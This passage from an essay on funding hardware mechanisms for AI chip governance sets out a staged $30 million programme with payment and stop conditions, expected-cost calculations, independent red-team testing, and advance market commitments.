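A donor doesn't have to guess every input at the start. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting a mechanism, then having world-class attackers test it, and only then manufacturing it. This order avoids wasting intelligence agencies' and chipmakers' time on designs that fail early.

The next table applies the idea to a $30 million programme. The budgets and thresholds are illustrative.

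| Stage | Budget | Release the next payment if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, one year | $3 million | They work on current AI servers with a slowdown below 2% | Attackers defeat them cheaply and the team can't repair the flaw |
| Complete prototype, one year | $9 million | Defeating each extra device costs more than a cheat would gain, and a possible adopter lends staff or hardware | A chipmaker or government has begun equivalent open work |
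| Pilot on full racks, one year | $18 million | Nothing further: industry or government takes over | False alarms or repairs cost more than owners will accept |

The tests cover adoption and displacement as well as engineering, because a device that passes every laboratory test can still be a bad use of the next $18 million if no one will install it or if Nvidia has just announced the same thing.

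If the first stage has a 40% chance of passing and the second a 50% chance, the average cost is $3 million + 0.4 × $9 million + 0.2 × $18 million = $10.2 million. If the whole programme still has a 1% chance of success, the cost per expected success falls from $3 billion to about $1 billion.

Tests are also sometimes wrong. If each of the first two wrongly stopped one good project in five, the return would fall to 0.64% and the cost per expected success would be about $1.6 billion, still much better than paying everything at once. Engineers also leave while a funder decides. To keep them, a donor could promise three months of salaries after each test, whatever the result.

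An independent red team, like the one at Lucid Computing's testbed, should decide whether a device has passed.

Different stages may need different kinds of funding. Kraprayoon recommends fast grants for early research, and focused research organisations or advance market commitments for work with clear technical milestones. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. For example, a donor might promise to pay $10,000 each for the first 1,000 enclosures to withstand an independent attack, or $10 million in total. If no company succeeded, the donor would keep the money.

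A project may pass its engineering tests and fail only on adoption. Closing it would lose the option to use the design in a crisis, while continuing at full speed would spend millions on a product nobody wants. The donor could instead pay three people about $1 million a year to keep the design working on new chips, and release the larger sum if a government or chipmaker asked for the design.
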